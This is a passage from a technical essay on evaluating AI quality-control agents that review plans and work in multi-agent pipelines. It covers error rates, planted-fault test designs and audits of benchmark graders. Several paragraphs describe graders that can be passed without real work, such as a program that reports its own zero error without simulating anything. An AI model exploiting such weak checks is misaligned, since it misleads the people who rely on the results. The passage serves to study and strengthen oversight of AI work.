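A small trained model then chooses a method for each check, such as a critique by a stronger model or a vote among several answers. It aims for the highest value of

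accuracy gain − *λ* × cost

where a larger *λ* means that the user is less willing to pay for accuracy. To save time, later steps start while the check is still running. If the check changes the earlier output enough to matter, Sherlock discards the steps that depended on it and runs them again.

The checks raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% across instruction, mathematics and programming tasks, compared with no checks. They cost 26.0% less than those of a rival system that searches for good workflows by trial and error. Starting later steps early cut the time to a fully checked result by up to 48.7%. The worker was again an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a stronger worker may make errors in different places.

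Sherlock takes the planner's list of steps as given. Ro and colleagues could damage only steps that existed, so their measurements don't cover steps the planner left out. In the customer example, Sherlock would check the query and the final percentage, and both would match their instructions. It might catch the omission if the plan began with a step defining a lost customer and the checker could see the manager's question.

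### What early and late checks cost

A plan is usually much shorter than the work it leads to. In Jiang and colleagues' two-agent teams, the worker typically cost 6.3 times as much per task as the planner. The ratio ranged from 2.1 for tasks on medical records to 13.8 for olympiad mathematics. In one set of runs on financial documents, the planner wrote an average of 634 tokens per task and the worker read 239,071.

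These ratios give a rough idea of when an early review pays for itself. Suppose writing a plan costs $1, reviewing it costs $1, and carrying it out costs $6.30. Each flawed plan the reviewer catches saves $6.30 of wasted work, so the review breaks even if it catches a flaw in about 16% of plans (1 ÷ 6.3). At a ratio of 13.8 the break-even point is about 7%, and at 2.1 it is about 48%. This assumes a later check would have found the same flaws. If it would have missed them, the early review also prevents a wrong result.

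A wrong rejection is also cheaper early on. It adds one more plan and one more review, which cost about $2 in this example, while a wrong rejection of finished work can mean redoing the whole job. But the $2 estimate leaves out the damage that Hao and colleagues measured, where the revised plan was worse than the original. Approving by default reduces that risk but lets more flawed plans through.

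Checks during the work fall in between, and how much extra computation they lead to depends on how much finished work the pipeline discards. VeriMAP restarts from the beginning whenever it makes a new plan. Sherlock keeps any step that didn't rely on the rejected output. ChatDev's added check against the task's objective ran only after the program was written, so fixing any problem it found meant more programming.

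### Plans that can only be judged after some work

Some flaws in a plan can't be seen until the worker has looked at the data. A reviewer reading the cancellation plan may not know how customers leave this firm, but the contract records would show it. VReAct's judge also kept raising an objection that only the first search could settle.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow with reviews at the start and end. Before carrying out a plan, the agent looks for unresolved choices that would affect the result and asks the user about them before starting any work that depends on the answer. At the end, it reviews the result if it has carried out a plan, noted a limitation, or passed 10 tool calls or five minutes of work. A separate review covers tool failures and any changes the agent made along the way. The agent can then correct the work, ask for clarification or report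 a qualified conclusion.

The opening review would catch the omission if the agent noticed that "lost" could mean more than "cancelled". The agent would then ask the manager, who can answer the question. The worker in Jiang and colleagues' teams couldn't have asked, because its instructions forbid requests for clarification.

A threshold of five minutes or 10 tool calls may not fall at the most useful moment. In the customer example, that moment comes right after the first query, when someone can compare 120 with the fall in the customer count. A planner could prepare by writing down the assumption that customers leave only by cancelling, and a test that would disprove it. VeriMAP has a place for such a test, but the worker would use up its three attempts on a problem that only the planner can fix before the failure reached the planner.

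## How to measure a QC agent

A pipeline's final pass rate, meaning the share of tasks that end in correct work, can't show whether the QC agent helped. It combines the performance of the planner, the worker and the QC agent in one number. Suppose three pipelines each finish 80% of their tasks correctly:

| Pipeline | Correct before review | What the QC agent does | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
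| A | 80% | approves everything | 80% |
| B | 60% | catches half of the wrong work, which the worker then fixes | 80% |
| C | 85% | asks for changes that break some correct work | 80% |

The QC agent contributes nothing in pipeline A, adds 20 points in B and takes away 5 in C. A developer has to measure the QC agent separately to see the difference.

### Verification value

The most direct way is to run the same tasks with and without the QC agent. Kim and colleagues call the difference verification value:

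verification value = score with the QC agent − score without it

A negative value means that the pipeline did better without its QC agent, as in TeamBench's comparison on 155 tasks.

The comparison is fair only if everything else stays the same, including the number of attempts. When a QC agent rejects a draft, the worker gets another attempt, which may help even if the rejection was a guess. To control for this, a developer can add a third set of runs in which the worker gets the extra attempts, but the only feedback is a fixed message to check its work again.

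The value of verification also depends on how well the worker repairs its errors. Luo and colleagues found that workers repaired an average of 49.36% of the errors their own checks correctly reported, with rates from 23.65% to 75.68% across ten models. The same QC agent could therefore look three times as useful with one worker as with another, even if its verdicts were equally good.

Researchers can exclude repair from the measurement by having the worker attempt each task several times and letting the QC agent choose one attempt. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which the floor is the success rate of a single attempt and the ceiling is that of a perfect chooser, which picks a correct attempt whenever there is one. If the floor is 50%, the ceiling is 70% and the QC agent's choices succeed 60% of the time, the agent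 has achieved half of the possible gain. But this only tests whether the agent can rank attempts, and an agent that ranks them well might still approve too many.

### Why both error rates are necessary

The false-accept and false-reject rates describe the verdicts themselves. Overall accuracy is not a substitute for them, because a lenient reviewer and a strict one can have the same accuracy. Suppose each of them judges 100 wrong and 100 correct submissions:

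| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 10% | 70% |
| Strict | 10% | 50% | 70% |

If only 300 of 1,000 submissions are wrong, the lenient reviewer's accuracy rises to 78% and the strict one's falls to 62%, although neither reviewer has changed. The lenient reviewer lets through 150 wrong submissions and rejects 70 correct ones, while the strict one lets through 30 and rejects 350. The strict reviewer prevents 120 more bad releases but makes 280 more needless rejections, so it is the better choice only if a bad release does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a needless rejection.

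Real reviewers can differ this much too. In BOBA-Bench's review test, the lenient Kimi K3 and the much stricter GPT-5.6 were each right about 52% of the time. In *ARE* (2025), which describes a platform for testing agents, a simple AI judge agreed with human labels on 72% of 450 agent runs, but only 53% of the runs it accepted had succeeded.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) combines the two rates into one score by subtracting the share of correct runs that a verifier rejects from the share of faulty runs that it rejects. A verifier can't raise this score by rejecting everything. But the lenient and strict reviewers above would both score 40 points, so a developer choosing between them still needs both rates.

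### Missing verdicts

A study should also report how often the QC agent returned no verdict. In TeamBench, counting missing verdicts as rejections more than halved the false-accept rate.

The effect was even larger for some of the checking programs studied in *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026). AI agents wrote a program to check the work on each task, and *Veritas* compared the programs' verdicts with those of the official graders. On one set of command-line tasks, the programs written by an agent called pi agreed most closely with the graders when they gave a verdict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. But they gave no verdict for 67 of 189 submissions. Counting every missing verdict as an error reduced kappa to 0.05, barely better than chance.

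Counting a missing verdict as a rejection suits a pipeline that holds back unapproved work, but in a pipeline that releases work after a timeout, a missing verdict has the same effect as an approval. If a study reports the raw number of missing verdicts, readers can recalculate the results for their own pipeline.

### How much an approval tells you

Users mostly want to know how likely approved work is to be wrong. As in the earlier example of 100 outputs, that depends on the QC agent's two error rates and on the base rate, the share of submissions that were wrong to begin with.

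Suppose 30% of submissions are wrong. The QC agent has TeamBench's average false-accept rate of 49.4%, and a false-reject rate of 19%, the highest among TeamBench's three models. Out of 1,000 submissions, this gives:

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 148 | 152 | 300 |
| Correct | 567 | 133 | 700 |
| Total | 715 | 285 | 1,000 |

Of the 715 approved submissions, 148 are wrong. The review lowered the share of wrong work from 30% to about 21%, but almost half of its rejections were mistakes.

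In general, if *w* is the share of submissions that are wrong, *α* the false-accept rate and *β* the false-reject rate, then

wrong share of approved work = *wα* / (*wα* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *β*))

The relationship is simpler in odds. An approval multiplies the odds that the work is wrong by *α*/(1 − *β*), which is 0.61 here. The odds start at 3 to 7, or 0.43, and fall to 0.26, a probability of 21%. The multiplier would be 0 for a perfect QC agent and 1 for one whose approvals are uninformative.

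With these error rates, approved work is wrong 3% of the time if 5% of submissions are wrong, and 61% of the time if 72% are. The share of approved work that is wrong in one pipeline may therefore not apply to another. The multiplier transfers better, but it can change too, because a stronger worker's remaining errors may be harder to spot.

### Unique detection

A QC agent can have a low false-accept rate and still mostly report problems that the worker's self-checks already found. Unique detection counts only the errors that those checks missed. If they missed 50 errors and the QC agent caught 20 of them, its unique detection rate is 40%.

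In the figures from Luo and colleagues, the workers' checks detected about 61 of every 100 wrong first solutions, and the workers repaired about 30 of those 61. About 70 solutions stayed wrong, and the workers' own checks had already reported an error in roughly 31 of them. A QC agent that only searched the logs for unresolved failures could catch those 31, or 44% of the wrong work, but its unique detection rate would be zero. The estimate is rough because it combines averages across models, and a worker may also have introduced new errors while attempting a repair.

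To measure unique detection, a developer can save the work at handover, along with the results of the worker's own checks. The grader and the QC agent then judge the saved work. Sion and April made a similar comparison of the worker's tests and the QC agent's, using seeded faults.

The same calculation works for any two checks. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports a test with 416 faults planted in the runs of medical agents. A rule-based checker detected 71% of the faults, a majority vote of AI judges detected 87%, and the two combined detected 97%. If the combination flags everything that either one flags, the judges caught about 90% of what the rules missed (26 of 29 percentage points), and the rules caught about 77% of what the judges missed (10 of 13 percentage points). The rule-based checker was therefore well worth keeping, even though it detected fewer faults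 than the judges.

### A four-cell test for plan flaws

An overall detection rate doesn't show whether a QC agent catches plan flaws or only execution errors. A test with four versions of each task could separate them. This is a proposed design, and no published study appears to have run all four cells. The customer example from earlier illustrates it, with 200 as the correct number of lost customers:

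| | Worker follows the plan | Worker makes an execution error |
|---|---|---|
| Plan is right | Counts cancellations and lapsed contracts, reports 200 | Counts both, but for the wrong quarter |
| Plan is flawed | Counts only cancellations, reports 120 | Counts only cancellations, for the wrong quarter |

The most important case to test is a flawed plan that the worker carries out perfectly. The work will pass every check of execution, but the QC agent should still reject it.

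The test would work like this:

1. Choose tasks with full written requirements and a reliable grader, and write a correct plan for each.
2. Copy each plan and plant one flaw in the copy, such as an omitted constraint.
3. Carry out both plans correctly, then copy each result and plant one execution error in the copy.
4. Run the grader on all four versions to confirm that only the one with no planted fault meets the requirements. This also catches cases in which two planted faults happen to cancel out.
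5. Show each version to the QC agent in a fresh session, without revealing which cell it comes from, and record the verdict and the reason.

Using the same tasks in every cell keeps differences in difficulty from distorting the comparison. Suppose the QC agent rejects 10% of correct work, 80% of work with only an execution error, 15% of work with only a plan flaw, and 82% of work with both. On average, it catches 59% of the wrong work. But it rejects work with only a plan flaw just 5 percentage points more often than correct work, so it barely detects plan flaws.

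A developer could run the test twice, first giving the QC agent only the brief and then adding the original request and the requirements. Comparing the runs would show how much the extra documents improve detection and whether they also make the agent reject more correct work.

#### Why the test needs separate results and reasons

An average score can hide this kind of failure. Sanayei and colleagues tested several verifiers on 637 pairs of agent runs. One run in each pair had a planted fault from one of 13 families, and the other had none. The verifier Autorubric scored 71 points overall when it could read the full log of the run. But it scored −94 on the family of faults in which the agent's claims conflicted with the final state of its files and data, so it rejected the clean runs in that family far more often than the faulty ones.

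Recording the reason matters because a QC agent can reject faulty work on the wrong grounds. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) reports an experiment where AI judges checked research claims with planted faults. On the 447 cases that both judges completed, the judge with a calculator found slightly more of the 484 planted faults than the judge without one (318 against 307), but gave fewer correct verdicts (383 against 415). Verdicts also varied between runs. Over five runs, the judge without a calculator gave the same verdict every time in 396 of 504 cases, and the judge with one did so in 259. Each version in the four-cell test would therefore need several reviews.

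#### Studies that come close

*EngTrace* (2025) ran a test similar to part of this design. It planted 60 one-digit errors and 60 conceptual errors, such as a misstated formula, in correct solutions to engineering problems. Each AI judge checked the damaged step and the original separately, and got credit only if it flagged the damaged step and not the original. A misstated formula resembles a flaw in a plan because every calculation that follows from it can be correct. But the judges were checking steps in one model's reasoning, with no separate planner or worker.

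Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, scored plans separately from execution on 4,209 cases. They suggest that a low planning score indicates a weak planner, while a high one with poor results indicates a problem in execution. Their benchmark tests planners rather than QC agents, but it could help researchers choose which flaws to plant. When GPT-5 had to write a complete plan in advance, 16.4% of its plans violated a constraint, 6.3% had a logical error, and only 0.3% misunderstood the goal. It would therefore be realistic for most of the planted flaws to be omitted or broken constraints, though a planner may misunderstand the goal more often when a business request is vague.

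### Scoring the plan and the execution separately

The Agent GPA (goal, plan, action) framework, which Jia and colleagues introduced in October 2025, distinguishes plan quality from plan adherence by using a separate AI judge for each, as described earlier. A flawed plan that the agent carries out perfectly should therefore get a low quality score and a high adherence score.

Jia and colleagues compared the judges, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, with people on 59 research runs that they had kept aside for testing:

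| Measure | Plan quality | Plan adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human scores (low, middle or high) | 69.5% | 86.4% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Consistency over five runs | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Marked errors that the judge found | 10 of 14 | 58 of 65 |
| Share of the judge's flags that matched marked errors | 37% | 52% |

(Consistency is Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means identical scores and 0 means agreement no better than chance.)

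The plan-quality judge did worse on every measure, but the evidence is limited because people had marked only 14 plan errors in the test runs. After automatic tuning, the judge caught only about three more of those 14 errors. An automatic scorer measured that improvement, and it was stricter than the human reviewers who produced the table's figures. The share of the judges' flags that matched human annotations is low partly because the annotators missed some real errors that the judges found.

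Plan quality also covers more than plan flaws. A good score requires the fewest steps that would work and the best tool for each, so a wasteful plan loses marks even if it would produce the right answer. A team that wants to find plan flaws should ask the judge only whether the plan would meet every requirement if the worker carried it out perfectly.

### Easy and hard cases

Detection rates also depend on how difficult the errors are. *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) measured this with an agent that controls a simulated household robot. The agent predicts the result of each action, and a verifier compares the prediction with a picture of what happened. If they don't match, the agent makes a new plan.

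Two graduate students labelled 300 of these comparisons. In 232, the robot's action had failed and nothing in the scene had changed, so a missing result was fairly easy to notice. For example, the agent expected the robot to pick up a pear, but there was no pear. In the other 68, the action had succeeded, and the verifier had to work out from the picture whether the change was the expected one. The verifier was right in 202 of the 232 easy cases (87%) and 44 of the 68 hard ones (65%).

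The verifier's overall accuracy was 82% only because most of the cases were easy. With equal numbers of easy and hard cases, it would have been about 76%. The study doesn't separate false accepts from false rejects in either group, so we can't tell whether the verifier was more lenient or stricter on hard cases than on easy ones.

A QC agent mostly receives errors that the worker missed, so a test with many crashes and missing files will make the agent look better than it is. Zhu and colleagues also point out that an action can match its prediction even when the strategy is wrong. Adding more hard cases of this type would therefore not replace the four-cell test.

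### When the grader is wrong

All of these measures assume that the grader is right. Suppose a perfect QC agent reviews 1,000 submissions, of which 300 are wrong, and the grader mistakenly passes 10% of the wrong submissions and fails 5% of the correct ones. The grader marks 305 submissions as wrong, including 35 correct ones that the QC agent rightly approved, so the QC agent appears to have a false-accept rate of 11.5% (35 of 305). The grader marks the other 695 as correct, including 30 wrong ones that the QC agent rightly rejected, so the QC agent also appears to have a false-reject rate of 4.3% (30 of 695). In general, a QC agent looks more lenient than it is when the grader fails correct submissions, and stricter than it is when the grader passes wrong ones.

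#### The Veritas audit

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported an audit of the graders behind several well-known benchmarks. One was Agents' Last Exam, where each task has its own scoring program. They examined the programs for 82 tasks, about 43,000 lines of code, in four steps:

1. An AI auditor read each program and listed the points where it decides between a pass and a fail. For each point, it wrote a near-miss, which is a wrong solution that should just fail, and an equivalent, which is a correct solution in a different form. It also reported suspected defects, 723 in all.
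2. A check that the reported code existed left 715.
3. A second AI agent tried to refute each report, for example by showing that the behaviour was intended or that another check would catch the problem. Any doubt counted as a refutation, and 158 reports survived.
4. The researchers ran counterexamples for 70 of the surviving reports on the real scoring programs. They confirmed 36 and refuted two, and one failed to run. The other 31 were inconclusive, because the benchmark's own reference solution didn't get full marks on the researchers' system.

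The confirmed defects affected 27 of the 82 tasks. In each, the scoring program either accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. The count would rise to 62 tasks if it included defects that survived attempts to refute them but that nobody confirmed by running them. As a control, Zhang and colleagues ran the auditor on a correct program and on one with a planted defect. It found the planted defect and reported nothing in the correct program.

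Most of the 158 surviving reports described scoring programs that were too lenient. One task was to assign transactions to customers, but the scoring program compared only five totals. It gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Another program checked a statistical script for certain text patterns and passed one that had replaced the survival times with random numbers.

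The audit shows that a grader can be wrong on a task, but not how often it misjudges real work. The auditor wrote its counterexamples to exploit weaknesses in the code, and agents doing the task honestly may rarely produce anything similar.

AI graders had problems too. MCP-Atlas, the benchmark Jiang and colleagues used for their plan reviewers, relies on an AI judge. When Zhang and colleagues submitted the same answers twice, the judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks. It also rejected correct paraphrases of the reference answer on 47 tasks. This is another reason not to read much into differences of a few points between plan reviewers' scores.

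#### Graders that reject correct work

In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found mostly the opposite problem in a benchmark they were building. Of 28 defects in their graders, 24 rejected correct work and only two accepted wrong work. The teams' different search methods may partly explain the difference. Liu and colleagues had first blamed the model for the discrepancy in all but one case, and investigating apparent failures tends to turn up graders that are too strict. The Veritas auditor wrote near-misses, which tend to expose graders that are too lenient.

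One of the two lenient graders, for a fluid-flow simulator, accepted the accuracy figure that the submitted program reported for itself. A 134-line program passed by evaluating formulas printed in the specification and reporting an error of zero, without simulating anything.

The two teams' methods suggest several checks to run on a grader before using it to measure a QC agent:

- The grader should accept the reference solution, reject an empty submission, and give the same results in three runs.
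- Deleting any one of the grader's checks should change its verdict on at least one test submission. If it doesn't, the test set can't show whether that check works.
- The method that the task prescribes should be able to reach the passing score.
- If several independent solutions agree with each other but not with the grader, someone should investigate the grader.
- The grader should calculate every figure from the submitted work and not rely on figures that the worker reports.

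A person should examine each disagreement between the grader's verdict and the expected one. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a study of AI reviewers for hardware designs, most reviewers at first seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one source. An audit of the study's grader showed that faulty grading had distorted this result.

### Planted and natural faults

The four-cell test uses planted faults because they have a known location and an exact control. Natural faults can also be too rare to study. *EngTrace* planted conceptual errors because its human-labelled data had almost none where the answer was correct, and Jia and colleagues had only 14 plan errors to work with.

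But planted faults may be easier to catch. In *RTLReviewBench*, twelve models reviewed the same 42 hardware designs with two types of bug. They missed the bug in 28 of 504 reviews when a language model had made it while writing the code, but in only 9 of 504 when researchers had planted it by changing a single operation, possibly because a swapped symbol stands out while a language model's mistake sits in code that otherwise looks right. The reviewers rejected about the same share of correct designs in both conditions (22% and 21%), so testing with planted bugs measured false rejects fairly but understated the rate of missed bugs.

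Sanayei and colleagues found a similar contrast with their own verifier, Sauron, which checks every claim against the agent's log or the final state before relying on it. Sauron detected 97% of the planted faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean runs. On a collection of real agent errors, it located 73% of those in research tasks and 43% of those in programming tasks. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because finding an error's exact location is harder than giving a verdict, and Sauron had no access to the final state in the second test.

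Real faults aren't always harder than planted ones, though. *DataTrace* (2026) reports how well three models traced faults in data-processing systems back to their cause. GPT-5 found the cause of 43% of the planted faults and 70% of the real ones. There were only ten real incidents, almost all of them logic mistakes that produced no error message, and none matched the planted types of fault. The models still ranked in the same order on both sets, so a test with planted faults may be good enough for choosing between models, even if it is a poor guide to the detection rate in use.

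The number of faults in each cell also has to reflect how often each kind occurs in practice. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) classified the critical errors in a set of customer-service tasks and found that 60.7% were in reasoning about the information so far, 14.8% in planning and 6.1% in actions. A team could estimate its QC agent's real detection rate by weighting each cell's result by how often that kind of error occurs in its own pipeline. The errors need careful labelling because, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found, people often blame a later step for an error that started in the plan.

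Natural flaws in plans are easier to use in tests than other natural errors. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) describes a mostly failed attempt to use real errors to test reviewers that check a batch of actions before any of them runs. Later actions in the recorded runs depended on the results of earlier ones, which the reviewer couldn't see, and it declared 83% to 100% of batches with three or more steps impossible to judge in full. A plan written before the work starts avoids much of this problem, so a team could collect flawed plans from its own records and use them alongside planted ones.

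A test that uses planted faults also needs a check for errors that were already there. Song scored reviewers only against the planted errors, so finding a genuine older defect counted as a false alarm. A reasonable procedure is to develop the test with planted faults and then confirm the results on a smaller set of real runs that people have labelled. *ARE* did this with its verifier, which agreed with the human labels on 98% of 450 runs.

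### Including the cost

A more expensive check isn't necessarily better. Ro and colleagues found that extra checks sometimes reduced accuracy by introducing conflicting judgements. In the test with planted faults, Sauron cost $0.21 per run and scored 95 points, while a rival verifier that read the full log cost $0.99 and scored 67. Removing the step in which Sauron verifies its own claims cut its cost by 40% and lowered its F1 score from 0.96 to 0.93. Whether that saving is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors it would let through are.

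The price of a review also leaves out the cost of redoing work that was wrongly rejected. In the earlier example with 1,000 submissions, suppose each review costs $0.20 and redoing a correct submission costs $2. The reviews cost $200 and the 133 wrong rejections add $266, so the 152 wrong submissions the QC agent catches cost about $3.07 each. If the worker's self-checks had already reported 60 of them, only 92 are new, and each new one costs about $5.07.
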